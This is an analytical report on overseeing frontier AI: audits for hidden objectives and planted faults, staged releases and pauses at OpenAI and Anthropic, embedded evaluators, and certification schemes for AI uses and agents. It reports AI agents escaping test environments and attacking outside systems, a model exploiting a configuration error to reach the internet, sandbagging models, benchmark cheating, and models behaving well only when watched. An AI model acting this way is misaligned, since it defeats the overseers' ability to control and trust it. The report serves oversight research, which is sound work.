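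Konrad and colleagues cite the 53-point gap in arguing that understanding a model's internals should not by itself decide whether people may use it. But whoever grants permission can refuse a model without being able to repair it, and a probe that detects a missed hazard but can't correct it could still be used to send the case to a doctor, as Basu and colleagues themselves suggest. Finding a fault is therefore useful even without a way to fix it, as long as false alarms are rare enough that people keep responding to alarms.

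### Whether the results carry over to real models

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its activations. A fault that develops gradually over a long and varied training run might leave no such signs. Auditors in these games also know that somebody has probably planted something, so they have reason to keep looking.

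Planted faults may in some ways be harder to find than faults a model develops on its own. AISI's team trained its models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about when to do it. A model that had to work this out for itself might write down its plan, which an auditor could read. But AISI's rules forbade training the models to defeat tools that read their internals, so a malicious developer could build a model that is harder to audit with those tools.

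How researchers plant a fault can also affect which tools seem to work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Three tools that used the models' internals helped to uncover the racial bias, but one of them made the auditor worse at finding a bias about age. Some models with planted faults from earlier research had lost much of their ability to hold a normal conversation, which makes them poor substitutes for a model that people would use. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that results from tools that read internals depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model.

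Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some types of model are harder to audit than others. The agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest. They don't know which type is most like a future frontier model.

This uncertainty greatly affects how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and that the audit wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance from 10% to about 5%. If it detects only 22%, the chance falls to about 9%, which is hardly worth the effort. Flagged models would also need careful follow-up, because about 60% of them would be harmless even with the better audit.

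Developers could narrow this uncertainty by planting several kinds of fault in copies of each new model and including those copies, along with harmless ones, in the real audit. They could then publish the detection and false-alarm rates with the audit's result. These rates wouldn't show how well the audit finds faults that nobody planted, but an audit that missed most of the planted ones would deserve little trust.

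## How AI companies stage the release of their strongest models

After testing a model, the largest AI companies now decide in stages who may use it. OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fluent text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so in February it released only a small version, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

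OpenAI spent the nine months looking for signs of misuse, while four research institutions studied the larger models privately. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text.

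This staged release was a sensible experiment, but the evidence it produced was weak. OpenAI couldn't see what people did with a model on their own computers, and a clean record for a small version didn't show much about one twelve times its size. The delay could help only while nobody else had a similar model, and two recent computer science graduates released their own full-size copy in August.

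Each stage was also permanent, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep and copy them. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. This let OpenAI see how people used the model and close the accounts of those who misused it.

### The stages today

A strong model can now pass through up to five stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | How the company can withdraw it |
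|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated computers | Stop the job |
| Staff use | Employees, often with access to company systems | Switch it off inside the company |
| Vetted access | Selected outsiders, such as security teams | Close their accounts |
| General release | Any customer, usually with stricter filters | Restrict or shut down the service |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | It can't |

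Few models go through all five stages. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Restricting access to vetted users gives defenders a head start, and having fewer users makes misuse easier to trace.

Releasing a model's weights requires stronger evidence than the other stages because the company can't correct a mistake afterward. Users can also train the model further and remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. That is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, though it depends on OpenAI's staff being at least as good at this training as any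 future attacker.

Employees may use a model with fewer filters, and the model may have access to the code that will train its successor. This internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight.

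### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links safeguards to what a model can do. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical capability if it could create new ones. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

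OpenAI must not deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since the company acted before it had proof of danger. But a Critical rating doesn't prevent a release. The later GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity and is publicly available.

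### OpenAI's scheme of November 2026

OpenAI tightened its rules after AI agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked outside systems in July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the new rules. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

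EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises what happens at each stage:

1. During research, the model has no live internet access. Monitors track everything it does, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the isolated environment to find its weaknesses.
2. Before staff can use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Staff can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
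3. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from staff use. Outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

The third step is closest to staged trust, because a model's record with staff becomes evidence for the next decision. The second step tests the monitors as well as the model, which matters because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed problems.

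OpenAI eventually wants each decision to rest on a safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of earlier misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

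### Pauses as revocation

OpenAI has stopped work on its strongest models at least twice. The first was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which the company described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

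The second lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated. In the same period it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

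The September pause was a real use of revocation. It covered a whole group of models instead of one, which was reasonable because a configuration error can affect every model in the same environment. Unlike Cruise, whose robotaxi permits were suspended by California, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again.

The company has since made it faster to stop a model. Its Control Room system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The output of the company's most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, which is good design because a failure of the control doesn't leave those models running unsupervised. The 35 seconds start when the instruction arrives, so the total delay also depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem. The system pauses the work automatically if a model reaches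 the internet, which is the most obvious problem.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures on 30 November 2026 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The first was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay.

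The second was a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The third was a 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to make future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic calls this wait an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

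The waiting period adds a badly needed stage, because a model that helps build its successor could pass a fault on to it, leaving people with two faulty models to deal with. The wait covers only capabilities research, so staff can presumably use the model for other work and learn how it behaves.

Two weeks would still provide only limited evidence. By the rule of three, even 100,000 independent tasks without a serious incident would be compatible with up to 3,000 incidents in the next 100 million. The record would also be less reassuring if the model could tell that people were watching it especially closely. A fixed wait is therefore most useful as a minimum, like California's 50,000 miles, with more time added if the results are unclear.

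### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would change. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results as medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
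| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run should start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. A wait before each new model is used for research has a larger effect because it recurs with every model.

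Lifland thinks the estimated delay of two or three days is slightly too low. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But even if the delay were several times longer, it would still be short.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. Its value then depends on how Anthropic uses the time, which might be enough to fix a known security weakness. Lifland argues that making the overall risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and therefore an agreement with China.

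The AI Futures Project also disagrees with making progress depend on safety cases. It would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland expects disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough to be unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. Inspectors can measure computing power, but a cap can't show whether a model is safe to use. The two rules seem to work better together, with the cap slowing every company and reviewers deciding whether each model is safe enough.

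### The outsiders inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models or commented on documents that companies gave them. Some now work inside the companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether Anthropic was keeping its commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

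In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive details. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

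METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much redaction matters. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

That may be a good reason, since a report that speeds up competitors could increase the risk it describes. The result is still what Seth and Sankarapu call a fragile claim, because outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR stated which important evidence it could and could not discuss, which was the most useful thing it could still do, because it lets readers see how much they have to take on trust.

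OpenAI has a similar programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, gives them a secure place to work on site and sets rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. An agreed scope is a weakness because a serious problem may lie in a part of the company that nobody thought to include.

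Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

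Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. A company that ended the arrangement after a bad report would attract a lot of attention. But the comparison with banks is misleading, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only tell people what it found.

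Having METR inside both companies lets its staff compare them, but it also creates a risk that any kind of fault its methods miss will be missed in both places. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release and now heads policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Repeatable tests would let a second team check METR's findings.

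In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

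Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. An auditor who starts before then can check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules are good enough.

### What moves a model up a stage

OpenAI bases its decisions to deploy a model on two reports. One assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the other assesses whether the safeguards work. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews both. Assessing the two separately is sensible because a model with dangerous capabilities and strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker model with no safeguards.

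However, the tests behind such reports can become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most tests of independent work, so they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

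People who use a model every day know things a test can miss, but 16 people is a very small sample. Even if all 16 had agreed that the model couldn't do the job, the survey would be compatible with about 17% of similar employees thinking it could. The respondents also worked for the company whose model was under review. A better test would give the model several weeks of a junior researcher's actual assignments and have someone assess the results without knowing who did the work.

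The rules for moving a model to the next stage of release are only partly fixed in advance. OpenAI defines its capability thresholds beforehand, but whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise a risk is a matter of judgement, much like California's test of unreasonable risk. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. A hospital would not lower its standards for surgeons because another hospital had. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can also raise its standard at short notice, which is better for safety but just as hard for outsiders to predict.

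OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact level of the first threshold or how a company would pass the check. Shared rules would weaken the excuse that a competitor has lower standards, but only if someone settles those details before a company has a model waiting for the check.

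### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the people who can approve a release are also responsible for the company's revenue. Utah's AI office and California's DMV have their own reasons to want a programme to succeed, but they don't earn money from each prescription or taxi ride.

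OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed a training run, though each decision put the company at some disadvantage. These decisions are good evidence that internal reviews can change what a company does. But both came within a few months of intense public attention, so they are weaker evidence of what the same companies would do in a year with little attention and a competitor close behind.

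Outsiders have less power. The evaluators can publish their findings, and the Accord is voluntary. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. A court order would be binding, but a lawsuit usually starts after the harm and can take years. Amodei proposes letting the government block commercial releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects many bad arguments over individual cases but supports the proposal because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

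### Whether a new model inherits its predecessor's record

AI companies release new models every few months, so each model has little time to build its own record, and developers rely on the records of earlier ones. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR, which reviewed the argument.

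Stating the scope of an assessment is much better than assuming that every new model is like the last. It also leaves more time for assessing major updates than repeating a full assessment for each minor one. Similarly, OpenAI's framework requires the company to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk. Every six months, the company must also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need an update (Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*).

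Both approaches mainly track changes in a model's capabilities, but its behaviour can also change. Calling a task a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less but barely affected Fable 5.1, so the older model's record would have been a poor guide to the newer one's tests.

An old model's record is limited evidence about a new model, because the new training may have changed the relevant behaviour. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it has, even a billion clean tasks by the old model can't make the developer much more than 90% confident in the new one. Only evidence from the new model, or a good reason to think that the training didn't change this behaviour, can reduce the remaining doubt.

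The safeguards around a model carry over to the next model more easily than the model's own record does. A spending limit or a system that halts a job in 35 seconds works much the same way whichever model is running, at least until a model becomes able to interfere with it. A developer could reasonably keep most of its confidence in these controls, test them against the new model, and start that model's own record from close to zero.

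A series of small updates can get around a waiting period. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, though Lifland's estimates generously assume a wait for every incremental improvement. If a company compares each update only with the one before, ten small steps could produce a very different model without triggering a wait. Comparing each update with the last model that went through a full review would prevent this.

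## Proposals to certify AI uses and AI agents

A hospital or bank with access to a model still has to decide whether to trust it with a particular job. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would help by having somebody certify the use, the agent or the product.

### Checking a use instead of explaining a model

Konrad and colleagues make the most developed argument for certifying uses. They reject what they call the "open-box fallacy", the belief that nobody should use an AI system in a sensitive field until somebody can explain its internals. They accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that tests miss. But an explanation is unnecessary if people can check the outputs independently, and it isn't enough if nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. A bank could fully understand a simple credit formula and still do harm by applying it to the wrong customers and refusing to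 hear appeals.

The proposals distinguish three kinds of check. Formal checks, such as computer-checked proofs, are decisive but cover only what somebody can state in a formal system. Empirical checks include clinical trials and crash statistics. Decisions that affect people's rights, such as hiring and sentencing, also need institutional checks such as appeals. Under the proposals, an AI in a field with no workable check may advise a named person but may not act alone. This limit is sensible if the person does more than approve whatever the AI suggests.

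This approach can also cover general-purpose models. A developer can't list every use of a model, but a hospital or employer that builds it into a consequential process can describe that one use and take responsibility for it. The same applies to models with openly available weights, though Konrad and colleagues concede that enforcement is harder for them.

### Six components and the weakest one

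Konrad and colleagues turn their six requirements into a standard called Verification Coverage, with a suggested measure for each component:

| Component | Question | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the authorised scope? | Share of logged requests inside the scope |
| Verifier strength | Can somebody check the outputs? | A check for each output, and data on how well evaluators cope with more capable models |
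| Monitoring maturity | Would anybody notice failures or drift after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented route, with response times and results |
| Revocation readiness | When and how would permission end? | Thresholds, incident triggers, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act |

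Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

Under this rule, a hospital with five of the six components in place scores 0 and may not use the system, even though its average would be 0.83. The rule is reasonable when nothing can replace the missing component.

The score measures the arrangements around a system, not how good the system is. An AI that was wrong half the time could score 1 on every measure if its owner had excellent checks and procedures. Konrad and colleagues therefore want the score to appear beside measures of capability, and they treat a pass as permission to consider a use, not as an instruction to go ahead. A larger weakness is that several measures reward documents, so a hospital could get credit for a surveillance plan that nobody carries out.

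### How five sectors score

Konrad and colleagues check the rules and practices of five sectors for each component. They rate a component "high" if law, regulation or routine practice provides it, "medium" if it is partial or voluntary, and "low" if it is thin or hard for people to use.

| Sector | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
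| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

Every sector has at least one low score, so if a low score counted as zero, the rule would withhold permission in all five. But the table describes each sector's general rules, and a careful hospital or lender could supply what those rules lack.

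Loan refusals in the US are relatively easy to contest because lenders must give specific reasons for them, but the public usually can't see whether a lender's model is getting worse. New York City requires a recent bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, but this doesn't necessarily give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result.

Criminal justice ranks worst. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they observed certain limits and cautions. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than a simple model with two inputs. A rule blocking such tools until someone could check them independently would have done some good.

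Medicine scores low for monitoring mainly because only 62 of 692 public documents (9.0%) for AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a forward-looking study after release. Konrad and colleagues later describe this as the share of devices with a surveillance plan, which overstates the evidence because a company could monitor its device without the public document mentioning it.

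In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. They found the trials through links in FDA documents, so they may have missed some, and they acknowledge that the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public can't see.

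The FDA's database of adverse events offers only limited reassurance. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found many entries missing, vague or misleading. It also found that the reports omit the main risks of AI devices, such as training data that doesn't represent the patients. Medicine's low score therefore seems fair, though the 9.0% figure alone can't establish it.

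Abulibdeh and colleagues illustrate what monitoring can reveal with a model from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals had adopted the model. An evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

### Scoring the Utah trial

Konrad and colleagues did not score Utah's trial of Doctronic, an AI that renews prescriptions. The scores below are the judgements of this report's author. They cover the first phase, in which physicians approve every renewal in advance, and the third, in which physicians review a sample afterwards.

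| Component | Phase one (author's judgement) | Phase three (author's judgement) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | 1 | 1 | The AI may only renew drugs on a fixed list |
| Verifier strength | 1 | 0 | Physicians go from checking every decision to checking 5–10% of renewals |
| Monitoring maturity | 0 | 0 | No benchmark measures the rate of harm, and there is no comparison group |
| Accountability clarity | 1 | 1 | Doctronic answers to the state, and injured patients can sue |
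| Contestability | 1 | 1 | Patients can ask for a physician at any point |
| Revocation readiness | 0 | 0 | The state can end the trial at any time, but no threshold or event triggers this |
| **Lowest score** | **0** | **0** | |

Some of these scores are debatable. A strict assessor might give contestability a 0 because the state hasn't published how long patients wait for a physician. The 1 for accountability is also borderline because Doctronic tried to disclaim malpractice liability.

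Under the weakest-component rule, Utah should not have started the trial. That seems too strict for phase one, because a physician approved each renewal and the purpose was to gather evidence. The missing surveillance plan matters much more in phase three, when most renewals get no individual check. A staged version of the rule would let full human review replace some components at first, then require all six before that review is reduced.

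Revocation would be the cheapest zero to fix, because the state could copy the automatic return to full review from its agreement with Nolla.

### Whether machines face a double standard

The proposal stems from a dispute about whether people expect too much explanation from machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are. For example, a loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, approve the loan, and later sincerely cite her income as the reason. Zerilli and colleagues still want AI decisions to come with the kind of explanation people give one another, rather than a full account of the system's internals.

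The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, believing this would stop cancer returning, until trials proved them wrong. London concludes that a general preference for simple models over more accurate ones could lead to deaths.

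People do seem to apply different standards. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to oppose it. It has two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If it is, people are mistaken to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

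In an experiment that bears on the first premise, psychologists asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. This supports Zerilli and colleagues, but people who were later shown the same pairs again tended to choose the face they had defended.

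Giving a reason can change what a person does next. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience will face awkward questions if she hires somebody less experienced the next day. Other people can hold her to her reason even if it didn't cause her decision. But if a company attaches a second program that writes plausible explanations for an AI's decisions, those explanations don't constrain the AI's later decisions.

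People also share many motives, so a patient can guess how a tired or greedy doctor might go wrong, but she has much less basis for guessing how a neural network might.

The second premise is weaker still. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that higher standards for algorithms are justified in two kinds of situation. A double standard also makes practical sense because transparency is easier to get from a model than from a person. A developer can copy a model, rerun it a thousand times and record everything inside it, which nobody can do to a judge.

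Explanation can also affect whether people use a system, and a very accurate medical system won't help patients if their doctors ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers should take this into account.

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, but using the prediction to decide whom to send home would have been disastrous. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the opaque model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that hospitals should use each system only for the exact decision they have tested it on.

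London's rule would have prevented the harm, but applying it requires someone to realise that predicting deaths and allocating beds are different decisions. More testing on old records would only have confirmed the model's accuracy again, while reading a simpler model revealed the problem before any patient was at risk. Explanation therefore seems most useful for finding out what to test. This fits a review of the medical debate in which Blackman and a co-author find a compelling case against opaque medical AI that acts on its own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

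### Hidden objectives

Checking outputs is hardest to defend when a model might behave well only while being checked. Konrad and colleagues concede this, and agree that inspecting the internals is plausibly the most direct way to find a deceptive objective. They also accept that such evidence is necessary wherever it is "the uniquely reliable signal". They still oppose requiring inspection for every use, citing the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues reported. However, a certifier can refuse a model without being able to repair it.

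The concession is right but doesn't go far enough, because none of the six components reflects it. An AI agent that controls a company's security systems could score 1 on all six without anyone having inspected the model's internals. A better reason not to require such an inspection everywhere is that current tools miss too many planted objectives for their results to serve as a pass mark.

The standard could instead have a seventh component for uses where one hidden failure could do serious and irreversible harm. The owner would have to show what would limit the damage if the system behaved well only when observed. The owner's case could include evidence from the model's internals, a human check on every action, or a limit that the system can't change. A $500 cap enforced by separate software would be enough for a system that pays invoices. An agent that can change its own permissions has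 no such limit, so its owner would need far better evidence than anyone can yet provide.

### Profiles for AI agents in banks

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for certifying agents. Hsu once led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from their guidance on managing model risk, so banks have no shared way to describe what an agent may do.

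A Reliability Profile covers one agent as a particular bank has set it up, including its model, tools and access rights. It states four things:

- **Autonomy**, on a scale of five tiers, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts without approval at the time.
- **Domain**, meaning the task, data, customers and jurisdiction.
- **Actions**, with separate lists of what the agent may and may not do, drawn from twelve classes that run from reading a file to creating other agents.
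- **Controls**, such as spending caps, restricted passwords and a tested off switch.

One example is an agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering. It may read the case, draft a summary and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve it. The agent may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. If it attempts a prohibited action or invents a fact during testing, it doesn't get a Profile, however well it did on average.

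The evidence comes at three levels. At the first, the bank compiles its own documents and settings. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the third, a qualified outsider does. Each of the four parts has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four, so a bank can't advertise independent verification if an outsider tested only the spending caps.

The design handles human approval especially well. A bank can't claim that a person supervises an agent just because the software has an "approve" button. If the records show people accepting everything almost immediately, the Profile must place the agent in a higher tier of autonomy. The bank can also plant wrong proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch, which is much better evidence of supervision than a written policy. If a clerk caught 27 out of 30, the 95% confidence interval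 for the true catch rate would run from about 73% to 98%.

A Profile becomes void if the agent moves into a new domain, gains a more consequential kind of action, loses an important control, or has its model changed in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. In the published examples, a Profile lasts one month at most. That suits automatic checks of an agent's settings, but independent testing could take so long that the certificate would expire soon after it arrived.

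Some banks now build thousands of agents on one shared platform, where a single faulty template for access rights could affect all of them. The platform would therefore need its own Profile, and if that Profile became void, so would every Profile that relied on it. This is a sensible way to handle correlated failure, though one mistake could take all of a bank's agents out of service.

The proposal is still a working draft. Hsu and colleagues list as open questions whether different reviewers would put the same agent in the same tier, and how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents recognise that they are being tested.

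### Four other certificate designs

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital licence for each use of an AI system. An assessor scores the use from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each score must reach a threshold that depends on the country and the field. In safety-critical fields, the bottom of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. If the threshold for human control were 80, a system that scored 83, with an interval from 77 to 89, could pass for office work but not for a power grid.

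The licence would expire on a set date. Authorities could revoke it earlier after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope or the discovery of false evidence, and a public log would record the revocation. Insurers could enforce the scheme by refusing to cover unlicensed systems.

The scores are the weak part. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass, so a higher score must mean less risk. The paper also does not explain how test results would become, say, an 80 for alignment. It overstates what cryptography can do as well. A digital fingerprint can prove that nobody altered an audit report after it was filed, but not that the report was true.

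*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels of authority for medical AI. A system first looks for problems and raises alerts. It may then make recommendations that people review, and finally take limited actions under continued supervision. The last level requires "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior", which doesn't specify a pass mark. The levels also don't specify what would move a system back down. A hospital would need to set the pass mark and the conditions for moving a system down in advance. How well a system raises alerts is only partial evidence of how well it would act.

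In 2025 Feng and colleagues proposed "autonomy certificates" for agents. A third party would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and setting. They define the levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. The levels are easy to understand, but the same level is much more dangerous in an agent that can move money than in one that can only read. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by listing actions separately.

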